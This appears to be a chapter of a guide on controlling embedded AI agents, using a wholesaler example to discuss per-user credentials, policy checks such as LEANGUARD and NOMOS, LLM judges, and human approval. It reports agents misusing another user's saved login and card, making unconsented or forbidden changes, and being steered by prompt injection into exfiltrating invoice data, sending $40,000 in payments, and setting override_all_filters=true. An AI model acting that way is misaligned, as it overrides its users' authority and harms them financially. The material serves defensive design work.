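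The danger was much greater when the only login in memory was someone else's, worded as if it belonged to the user. All seven models then used the other person's login in 80–94% of runs and changed that person's account in up to 43%. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine automatic tests of whether it had done the task. The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in a company, because So and colleagues set up these conditions to provoke mistakes. But the same conditions could easily occur at the wholesaler. If the agent has saved Ana's login for a supplier's website and Ben, who has never used the site, asks it to check a delivery, the only login it finds is Ana's.

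Naming the owner in the sentence that contained the login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 pairs of runs. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own logins was less effective, reducing misuse of unlabelled logins from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. Labels have to name the right owner, however. When the note wrongly named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. With another wording, the counts were 32 and 30. So and colleagues recommend labels in addition to a separate memory for each user. The wholesaler can also keep passwords in the harness, where the model can't read them.

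Preferences can carry over between users too. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) collects cases in which agents applied one user's preferences to another, although the notes were labelled by user and the agents were told in the prompt not to copy preferences between users. If Ana likes to keep 200 cases in reserve and Ben likes to keep 100, the agent could use her figure for his products and order too much, even though it reveals no secret.

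### Why the model can't say who is asking

The application should take the requester's name from their login and attach it to the function call itself, as CrabOS does. For the five o'clock run, the name comes from the schedule's entry in the database. If the model instead fills in the name as an argument, as in `get_price("lemonade", user="Ana")`, Ben can write "I'm asking for Ana", and the model may well enter her name, in which case the check would pass.

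In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) objects to any design in which the model supplies both the action and the evidence that the action is allowed. He examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers restrict which functions an agent can call, but by default none checked whether the agent was authorised to make a particular call with the values it contained. Developers can add that check, as the VIVID team did with its gateway, but only if they know it is missing.

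In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) suggest that the system should check every request the model makes, as an operating system checks a user's requests. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. These agents were personal assistants that run on a user's own computer, and developers control such assistants less tightly than embedded agents.

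The model itself can also guard information, and often does it well. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models answer questions about restricted data from several simulated users, some of whom falsely claimed to have permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the data but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for protection and 84.1 for helpfulness. Its protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have missed the decline. The open model GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. But even a small failure rate is hard to accept when a database can check Ben's login against an access list and get the same answer every time.

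### When two users disagree

Access rights don't settle a disagreement between people who both have them. If Ana asks for 180 cases of lemonade and Ben asks for 120, the application allows either order. Yang and colleagues tested whether models can choose between such requests when they know each person's rank. In one scenario, a chief executive halts a project and an engineer asks the agent to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the right instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 86% to 62%.

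The ranks made the tests easy to score, but Yang and colleagues don't recommend them for real workplaces, where following seniority could reinforce power imbalances. They would rather base authority on explicit rules of ownership or delegation. The wholesaler could assign each product to one planner. If lemonade is Ana's, the agent drafts her 180 cases and attaches Ben's request as a comment. If a product has no owner, the agent should leave the existing draft alone and ask both planners, since following the latest message would let them overrule each other without noticing.

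### When the owner of a job loses access

Ana set up the five o'clock run, so under the combined arrangement it can use only what she is allowed to see. Then she moves to the sales department, and a manager removes her access to prices. If the application checked her rights only when she created the schedule, the agent will keep reading prices on her behalf every morning. The agent would also keep reading them if it had its own account and no named owner, and perhaps nobody would remember who had asked for the run.

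The application should check Ana's current rights at every call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a change in permissions has to interrupt agents that are already working. It also warns of orphaned agents, which keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If the five o'clock run has handed a price comparison to a second agent, the application must check that agent's calls against Ana's rights too.

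Suppose the manager removes Ana's access at 5:10, after the agent has read the lemonade price. Under Liu's rule, the harness rebuilds the context for each model call from what the people concerned are allowed to see at that moment. The next call therefore won't include the price, but a call already in progress can still use it. Drafts that the agent saved at 5:05 still contain totals, which the application has to hide from Ana separately.

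If the run stops, the planners find no drafts on Thursday morning and can't tell this from a day when the wholesaler has enough of everything. The application should tell a manager that the run has lost its owner and ask for a new one.

### Who is responsible for the agent's work

Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* set out how agents should behave in shared software. Teams use Linear to plan and track their work, and people can assign tasks in it to an agent. An agent should always identify itself as one, and Linear puts a small badge beside its name in the list of users so that nobody mistakes it for a person. The agent should also show whether it is thinking, waiting, working or finished, let people inspect its tool calls and reasoning, and step back immediately when someone asks it to.

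Linear says that "An agent cannot be held accountable." When someone delegates a task to an agent, the task still shows the name of the person responsible for it. Responsibility is clear when Ana asks for an order, but less clear for the five o'clock run, where the person who approves a draft may have had no say in how the agent prepared it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, divides the responsibility further. A company should name the people who define an agent's job, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise important actions and approve changes. The deployment owner, who defines the job, remains accountable for the results. In the apple juice example, where the agent confused bottles with cases and drafted an €1,800 order, Ben would be responsible for approving it and the deployment owner for letting the agent run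 without a check on units. Both documents are recommendations, and neither includes a test of whether naming people reduces mistakes. But if the history shows only "stock agent", the wholesaler can't find out who asked for an order or who gave the agent the right to draft it.

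## Rules the application checks before an action runs

Ana and an agent working for her may both order lemonade, but the wholesaler has rules for every order. It buys only from approved suppliers, and a planner must approve anything above €2,000. An application can enforce such rules in its policy check, before a proposed tool call runs.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in enough detail to follow one order through it. The rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people write mathematical proofs about their code and have a computer verify them.

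1. **Intercept.** The model writes an ordinary tool call, such as `place_order("lemonade", 180)`. The program around the model catches the call before the function runs and treats it as untrusted data.
2. **Fetch the facts.** The check reads the supplier, its status and the current price from the application's own records, and notes which version of those records it used.
3. **Evaluate the rules.** Ordinary code compares the call with the facts and with a journal of earlier calls.
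4. **Reserve.** If the rules allow the order, the system writes in the journal that the order is on its way, and only then runs the function.
5. **Record the outcome.** The journal entry ends as a success, a failure or "unknown", for example when the connection dropped before the supplier's system replied.

The second step prevents the model from satisfying a rule just by claiming it has been met. If a supplier's email contains the sentence "Ana has already approved this order", the application does not treat it as evidence of approval. An approval counts only if the application has a record of it for that exact order, and it can be used only once.

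### Permits, requirements and prohibitions

LEANGUARD has three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in a class that the agent may perform at all. A requirement is a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks an action outright. The check allows a call if at least one permit holds, every requirement that applies holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation runs without an error. In symbols, with p for permits, r for requirements and f for prohibitions:

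allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no error

Here ⇔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The wholesaler could write four rules for `place_order`:

- Permit: the stock agent may order products that the wholesaler already sells.
- Requirement: the supplier is on the approved list.
- Requirement: the total is at most €2,000, or a planner has approved this exact order.
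- Prohibition: the product is under a safety recall.

| Proposed order | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cases of lemonade, €1,350 | the permit and both requirements hold, and there is no recall | allow |
| 300 cases of lemonade, €2,250, no approval | the requirement about the total fails | refuse |
| 180 cases from an unknown supplier, €1,200 | the requirement about suppliers fails | refuse |
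| a coffee machine for the office, €300 | no permit covers it | refuse |
| 60 cases of recalled iced tea, approved by Ben | the prohibition applies | refuse |
| 180 cases of lemonade while the price feed is down | the check can't calculate the total | refuse |

The check refuses the coffee machine because nobody wrote a permit for it, even though it breaks no requirement or prohibition. A forgotten permit therefore leads to a refusal. The check still refuses the iced tea after Ben approves it, because his approval satisfies a requirement but doesn't lift the prohibition.

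The last row shows why the formula needs its final condition. If the list of recalls fails to load, a simple program would search an empty list for iced tea, find nothing and treat the tea as not recalled. LEANGUARD distinguishes "the answer is no" from "there is no answer" and blocks the order in the second case. The drawback for the wholesaler is that when a feed breaks, the agent can't order anything that depends on it until somebody repairs the feed.

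### Counting earlier orders

On Thursday the agent proposes an order for €1,900 of mineral water, and an hour later it proposes another. Each is below the €2,000 limit, so both pass, and the wholesaler has spent €3,800 without a planner's approval. Because the rule applies to single orders, an agent can get around it without any bad intention.

To close the gap, the rule has to count what the agent has already ordered. It could cap the day's unapproved orders from one supplier, including the new order, at €2,000. The check would then allow the first €1,900 order but refuse the second, which would bring the total to €3,800. The same rule would stop `restock_drinks`, the function that placed nine orders of €1,350 each, at its second order if one supplier provided all nine drinks.

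The wholesaler still has to choose which orders to add together. A total per supplier lets the agent spend €1,900 with each of five suppliers, but with a single total for all of them, the lemonade order might block the yoghurt order. A total per calendar day allows one order just before midnight and another just after, so a moving 24-hour window is safer.

LEANGUARD can express rules about the past with three operators, each of which can cover a limited time or only the events that concern one customer, conversation or record:

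- *Once* holds if a matching event happened earlier. The wholesaler could require that the agent has at some point read the lemonade stock.
- *Previous* holds if the last relevant event was of a certain kind, for example if the last thing the agent did with lemonade was to read its stock.
- *Since* holds if a condition has been true continuously since an earlier event. The agent has read the stock, and nobody has corrected it since.

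The third would catch the case in which Ben recounts the pallets while the agent is working, provided that his correction reaches the journal.

Because of the reservation in step 4, LEANGUARD counts an order toward the total as soon as it is on its way. If the journal listed only completed orders, an agent could send two orders a second apart and both would pass, each checked against an earlier total of zero. An order with an unknown outcome stays in the total, and the system doesn't repeat it automatically.

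*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) applies the same idea to chains of steps that look harmless one at a time. Reading a password file, encoding it and sending data to a website can each be legitimate, but together they suggest theft. The program checks for seven such chains. It can also let an action run with a warning or send it to a person for review, as it does when the checker itself fails. It gave the expected verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang had already used those scenarios to correct its rules.

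### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of calls, their program gives the answer its formal definition requires. Lean verifies the proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so checking an order doesn't require a new proof. The proofs rule out mistakes such as a miscalculated time window, but not mistakes in the rules themselves. If someone at the wholesaler types €20,000 instead of the policy's €2,000, LEANGUARD will enforce €20,000.

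The guarantee is that the agent can't make a change that the written rules forbid, and it depends on two conditions.

First, the facts the check uses must be accurate. If the price feed reports €0.75 for a case of lemonade instead of €7.50, the check values an order for 1,800 cases at €1,350 and allows it, but the supplier will invoice €13,500.

Second, every call that can have consequences must pass through the check. An agent that can also click "send order" in Ana's browser, or write to the supplier by email, can bypass it. This condition is easier to meet with an embedded agent than with one that operates a whole computer, because the application supplies all of the embedded agent's functions.

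### What the check stopped and what it cost

The first test used τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench mentioned earlier. In it, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company and has to follow each company's written policy. The LEANGUARD team turned the parts of these policies that a check on tool calls can enforce into 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks.

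Without the check, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it they made none, but this was guaranteed because the same rules defined violations and blocked them. The effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the check, 68.9% when a refusal told them only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be chance, but it averages a loss of 7.9 points in the shop with small gains in the other two companies.

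The hints help because an agent that doesn't know why a call failed often repeats it. With hints, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents met the missing condition and then completed the action 48 times, up from 34. It is therefore better for the application to answer "Refused: lemonade orders today would total €2,250, limit €2,000" than only "refused".

The team also wrote a search for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable. Suppose the agent has already ordered €1,350 of lemonade and asks for two more pallets at €450 each, which would bring the total to €2,250. One pallet would bring it to €1,800, and the search could prove that the rules allow this. It found an acceptable change for 88 of 252 recorded refusals that involved a wrong value in the call, usually within two milliseconds. LEANGUARD doesn't use the search in live runs yet, and a planner would still have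 to decide whether one pallet would be useful.

The second test, on an attack benchmark called DTap, produced a much larger effect and a much larger cost.

| DTap result | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the request itself, and an indirect one hides it in data the agent reads.

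Most of the lost tasks failed because of how the team had set up the permissions. In these runs the agent could read the customer's own records and public data, but it had no permission to change anything, and nobody was there to confirm a change. So it could not book a trip or buy a share for either an attacker or a customer. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 66.6% to zero in travel and from 86.7% to zero in finance. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely need a change, it stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

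Sankar and colleagues traced 1,918 legitimate tasks that an agent completed without the check but failed with it. In 992 of them, all medical, the check blocked the agent from registering the patient, and little else could work after that. Another 810 required a change that the agent had no right or approval to make. In only 103 tasks, the first failure occurred because the system lacked information or couldn't determine what a call would do.

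The 5.9% comes from the same set-up. An agent that can't buy anything is safe from attacks that make it buy, so the figure reflects the most protection the check could give, not what a useful policy would give. The wholesaler needs an agent that can place orders of up to €2,000, and the DTap test includes nothing comparable. The τ²-bench test allows changes but includes no attacks on the agent.

### Rules in the prompt

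Writing a rule into the model's standing instructions takes one sentence and no code. In τ²-bench, every agent has the company's policy in its instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters still broke the policy in 66.3% of the changes it attempted for the airline and 30.8% of those it attempted for the shop.

This is far more than one would expect from LEANGUARD's 33 forbidden changes. The models were different, but most of the gap probably comes from confirmations. Agents often changed a booking without the customer's explicit "yes". Yu and colleagues counted those changes, whereas Sankar and colleagues couldn't reconstruct consent from their recordings and call their figure a minimum. Under a looser reading of the policy, where one "yes" covers several announced changes, the rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%.

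*Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of an assistant that turns ordinary questions into searches of a satellite image catalogue. The assistant ran with no protection, with safety instructions in its prompt, or behind a separate guard agent that intercepts messages before they reach it. The guard was built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Another language model attacked the assistant over several rounds of conversation, and a third scored each attack from 0 to 1.

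The instructions made the assistant more resistant, but a few attacks still succeeded completely. In attempts to manipulate the search requests, the average score with instructions was 0.091 and the median was 0, but the maximum was 1.0. In some of these cases, the attacker had posed as an engineer and persuaded the assistant to add settings such as `override_all_filters=true`. A low average is not enough protection if a single successful attack could place an order for €15,000.

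The separate guard brought every score to 0. But Gao and colleagues found conversations with it "overly rigid" and ran the rest of their experiments without it. A guard that blocked every message would also score 0, and they don't report how many ordinary requests this one blocked. They call the results preliminary and tested only inexpensive models. The guard also filters conversation, so it is a weaker precedent for the wholesaler than a check on the values in a tool call.

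Yu and colleagues measured how well defences stopped attacks in a simulated bank and how much they interfered with legitimate work. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Marking untrusted text in the prompt reduced this to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request reduced it to 31.9%. Neither interfered much with legitimate work. With a check outside the model, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. That drop could be due to chance, because the test used only 16 different tasks.

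### A second model as judge

Some rules are hard to write as code because they concern what is said in a conversation. An airline's policy may require the agent to offer insurance and get an answer before it books. The tool call that makes the booking looks the same whether or not the agent did this.

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model to check each change the agent proposes before it runs. This model receives the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist that a language model wrote in advance for the function being called. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short explanation of what the agent should do next. It does not check calls that only read data.

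The test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with the same model as agent and judge. It compared the method with ToolGuard, whose code has access to the call but not the conversation. The figures are the shares of tasks that succeeded on all four attempts.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

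Almost all of the improvement came from refusals in the 24 tasks where the customer wants something the policy forbids. With the judge, all three agents handled all 24 correctly every time. The judge made almost no difference in the other 26 tasks, where the agent has to make a change. GPT-5.4 completed five of those reliably with or without the judge. The judge added one reliably completed task in the shop and one at the telephone company, out of 114 tasks in each.

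The dialogue was essential. When Kang and colleagues gave the judge the policy without the dialogue, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that needed a change. They count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as depending on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. Using a separate judge also helped. When the agent reviewed its own call against the same policy and checklist, GPT-5.4's result rose only from 46% to 50%.

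This is an argument against checks that look at one call in isolation, and it applies less to LEANGUARD, which keeps a journal and can require a recorded confirmation. But something has to turn the conversation into that record. In the τ²-bench runs, a language model did this in place of a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded approvals that didn't match what the customer had agreed to. An embedded agent has an advantage here because its application can show Ana a button, and ordinary code can check whether she clicked it without having to interpret a chat message like "fine, go ahead".

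A judge that reads the conversation can also be misled by false claims in it. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of forbidden requests that GPT-5.4 with a judge handled correctly on every attempt fell from 24 to 21. This was still better than the 18 it handled correctly without a judge. Kang and colleagues describe their system as probabilistic, meaning that it makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

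A judge of this kind also slows conversations down. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt one, conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds under their own rule-based check. The judge made 347 extra model calls in 250 conversations, while the rule-based check took about three millionths of a second per decision. The agent completed a similar number of tasks under both, with no significant difference.

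### Rules compiled from a written policy

Companies usually have their rules in a document, and somebody has to translate it into rules the application can check. NOMOS automates most of this in four passes. The first splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using only conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, such as "the user has confirmed". The model does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most of the attempts produce. The third pass uses ordinary code to look for defective rules, and the fourth writes out the remaining rules with the sentences they came from.

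The third pass is needed because a rule can look sensible and still be unusable. Suppose the wholesaler's policy contains the line "check the stock before doing anything else". A language model might turn this into a rule that refuses every call until the agent has used `read_stock`. The rule would also refuse the call to `read_stock`, so the agent could never begin. Yu and colleagues found this problem in the shop's policy, where a rule about identifying the customer blocked the two functions that identify customers. Another rule required the user's approval for looking up a flight. Others relied on a value that the function being checked doesn't receive.

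The third pass repairs or rejects such rules by comparing names to determine which functions exist, what values they take, and which of them can satisfy each condition. When the team generated candidate rules and then switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never work.

A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy it came from. One clause for the telephone company required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues find such errors by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent that ran without a check. This rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well, a clear sign that the rule was wrong. The wholesaler could test a new rule the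 same way on last month's orders before switching it on.

With the compiled rules in force, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so the result is less circular than LEANGUARD's zero. Of the 40 violations left in the shop, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

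The airline figure is partly due to the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. The agent also completed more tasks on a single attempt, 47.6% instead of 39.2%, because many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the booking. That gain was within the range of chance, but the gains in tasks completed on two, three or four attempts in a row were not.

The amount of lost work varied much more in AgentDojo, a set of four simulated workplaces with hidden attacks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the team wrote some.

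| Workplace | Attacks that succeeded, without → with rules | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office documents and email | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Most of the rules check whether the user named the person, address or account that the agent is about to act on. They block an attacker's address, but also anything the agent finds by reading. If Ana asks for lemonade from a named supplier, the order passes. But if she asks the agent to write to whoever complained about Friday's delivery, it has to look up the name, so the rule blocks the message. The Slack tasks often require this kind of lookup. Before adopting such a rule, a company can estimate how often it would block legitimate requests by counting how many old requests leave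 the agent to find the recipient.

### Permitted and still wrong

A policy check compares an action only with written rules, so it can miss a mistake that no rule covers. In the apple juice order, the agent confused bottles with cases, but the order meets every condition in the formula: it goes to an approved supplier, costs €1,800, involves no recalled product and is the first order of the day. The order therefore passes the check, and the wholesaler gets 60 days' supply of a juice that keeps for three weeks.

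A more troubling case arose in the bank simulation, where the rules allowed payments to anyone the user had named or paid before. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the attacker's payment to somebody in the user's payment history instead of to the attacker, and the check let it through. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and moved $41,250 in all. Of that, $40,000 left in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The benchmark didn't count these attacks as successful because the attackers gained nothing, even though the user lost the money.

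Yu and colleagues suggest that a stricter rule could tie each payment to a request for that payment, but they haven't tested one. The wholesaler can likewise require that no order exceed what it will sell before the product expires. For the juice, that limit is 2 × 21 = 42 cases, so the check would refuse an order for 120. Each such rule blocks one kind of wrong order, provided that the application holds the necessary facts, here the daily sales and the shelf life. It can also block a good order, such as a large delivery for a hotel that has just become a customer.

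A check on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent writes. In the DTap test, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD. The agent didn't change a record in any of them, and in 158 it called no function. The harm was in its answers, for example a wrong amount for a bill or a false reason to ask for someone's passport details. If the wholesaler's agent told Ana there were 600 cases of lemonade in stock when there were 420, she might order nothing, and no rule about orders would apply.

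The application can't catch some mistakes because it doesn't have the relevant facts. Suppose the agent drafts an order for 240 cases of lemonade, totalling €1,800, for a festival weekend, and Ben heard on the radio that morning that the festival has been cancelled. The supplier, the total and the shelf life all pass the checks. The stock application has no record of the festival, so only someone who knows about the cancellation can tell that the order is wrong.

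## Human approval, stopping and undoing

Ben knew that the festival was cancelled, so he could have stopped the order for 240 cases if the application had shown it to him in time. A designer can involve people at different points. Suppose the agent has ten orders to send on Thursday morning.

| Arrangement | What happens to the ten orders |
|---|---|
| Approve each action | Ben confirms ten orders, one after another |
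| Approve a plan | Ben reads one list of ten orders, and the agent then sends them |
| Review afterwards | the agent sends all ten, and Ben reads the list at nine o'clock |
| Act within a limit | the agent sends every order up to €2,000, and Ben sees only the larger ones |

If Ben approves a plan to send ten orders, the application has to store the list of those orders and refuse anything that isn't on it. Otherwise the agent could send an eleventh order under the same approval.

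*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends giving agents more freedom in stages, and only when measurements show that they have become more reliable. Its framework contains no measurements, so the wholesaler has to decide when to move to the next stage by comparing what asking for approval costs with what it saves.

### When asking pays

Let p be the probability that an order is wrong, L the loss if a wrong order goes out, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the reviewer's time. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss per order is p × L. If it asks, the wholesaler pays c every time and still loses L when the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

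p × L × d > c

Suppose one order in a hundred is wrong, a wrong order costs €400, and asking Ben takes €2 of his time. If Ben catches every error, asking saves 0.01 × €400 = €4 per order, so the agent should ask. If he catches only 30% of errors, asking saves 0.01 × €400 × 0.3 = €1.20 per order, which is less than it costs. Asking breaks even when he catches 50% of errors.

Being able to undo an order lowers L. If the supplier accepts cancellations until noon for a fee of €50, even a perfect reviewer saves only 0.01 × 50 × 1 = €0.50 per order, so it is cheaper to send the order without review and cancel it if it is wrong. But somebody has to notice the error before noon, or the loss is still €400. If somebody notices with probability u, the expected loss per order is 0.01 × (50u + 400 × (1 − u)). Sending without review is therefore cheaper than asking a perfect reviewer, which costs €2, only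 when u is above 57%.

The formula also leaves out good orders that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If Ben rejects 10% of them and each rejection costs €10 in delays, asking for his approval costs another 0.99 × 0.10 × €10 = €0.99 per order. He would then have to catch about 75% of errors before asking him to approve orders saves money.

Eric Horvitz set out this kind of reasoning in 1999 in his work on mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the next step. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, which Horvitz co-wrote with Bansal, Vaughan and others, describes later work of this kind, in which the program also used changing colours to show users its confidence that it had interpreted them correctly. The arithmetic is easy, but a company rarely knows the value of d.

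### How often people approve, and what they miss

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

To find out what people miss, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

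If Ben were as inattentive as these testers, asking him about an order would save 0.01 × 400 × 0.136 = €0.54. The possible loss would have to exceed about €1,470 for asking to be worth €2. After 50 requests, with d at 5%, the loss would have to exceed €4,000. An agent that asks about every small order may therefore make the planners less likely to catch a mistake in a large one.

Ben may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study to support a new default setting, in which an automated classifier, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

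People did better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

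The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. So in this study, people who approved each action did at least roughly as well as an automated reviewer. They had only 18 requests to read, all in ordinary language, which may partly explain why this result differs from Anthropic's.

The standing rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved the requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. The rules reduced requests from 18 to 10.9 on average, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time. The wholesaler's €2,000 limit avoids this problem for smaller orders because those orders are settled in advance.

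People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported by The Decoder in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a third-party summary on jc-aiwiki, that share rises to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual.

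More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

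People seem to read plans more carefully than requests for single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They probably reject some of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is wrong. Still, one list of ten orders interrupts Ben once instead of ten times, and he can compare the orders.

The wholesaler can measure d by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong draft that the application can't send. If Ben catches 6 out of 20 of these drafts, d is 0.3. VIVID's low error rate came without a measurement of d.

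### What an approval has to show

A reviewer can't catch an error that the approval request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains data they wanted to withhold.

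The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests like this. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
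| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the problem passed through several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Real reviewers would see a much smaller share, so they might be less alert than these volunteers.

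For the apple juice order, in which the agent confused bottles with cases, a good request could look like this:

| Part of the request | What Ben sees |
|---|---|
| Exact change | send an order for 120 cases at €15, total €1,800 |
| Affected record | fresh apple juice, 40 cases in stock |
| Combined effect | this order is 60 days' supply, and the juice keeps for 21 days |
| Sources | forecast of "120 bottles", stock count, supplier's price, each with the time of reading |
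| Way back | the supplier accepts cancellations until noon |

The combined effect would alert Ben when the total alone would not. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can reverse the action, as the last row does. Many current requests show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that file contains.

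The application should fill in the approval request from its own records, because an agent's account of its work is poor evidence of what it did. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine people read agents' text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and could barely tell whether an agent had followed instructions about how to work. Checking the logs of tool calls gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. The application should also give Ben a list of every record that changed when he reviews the work afterwards.

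Records can also have gaps. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' fourth screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, so a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. Like LEANGUARD, the monitor doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign that an action is safe.

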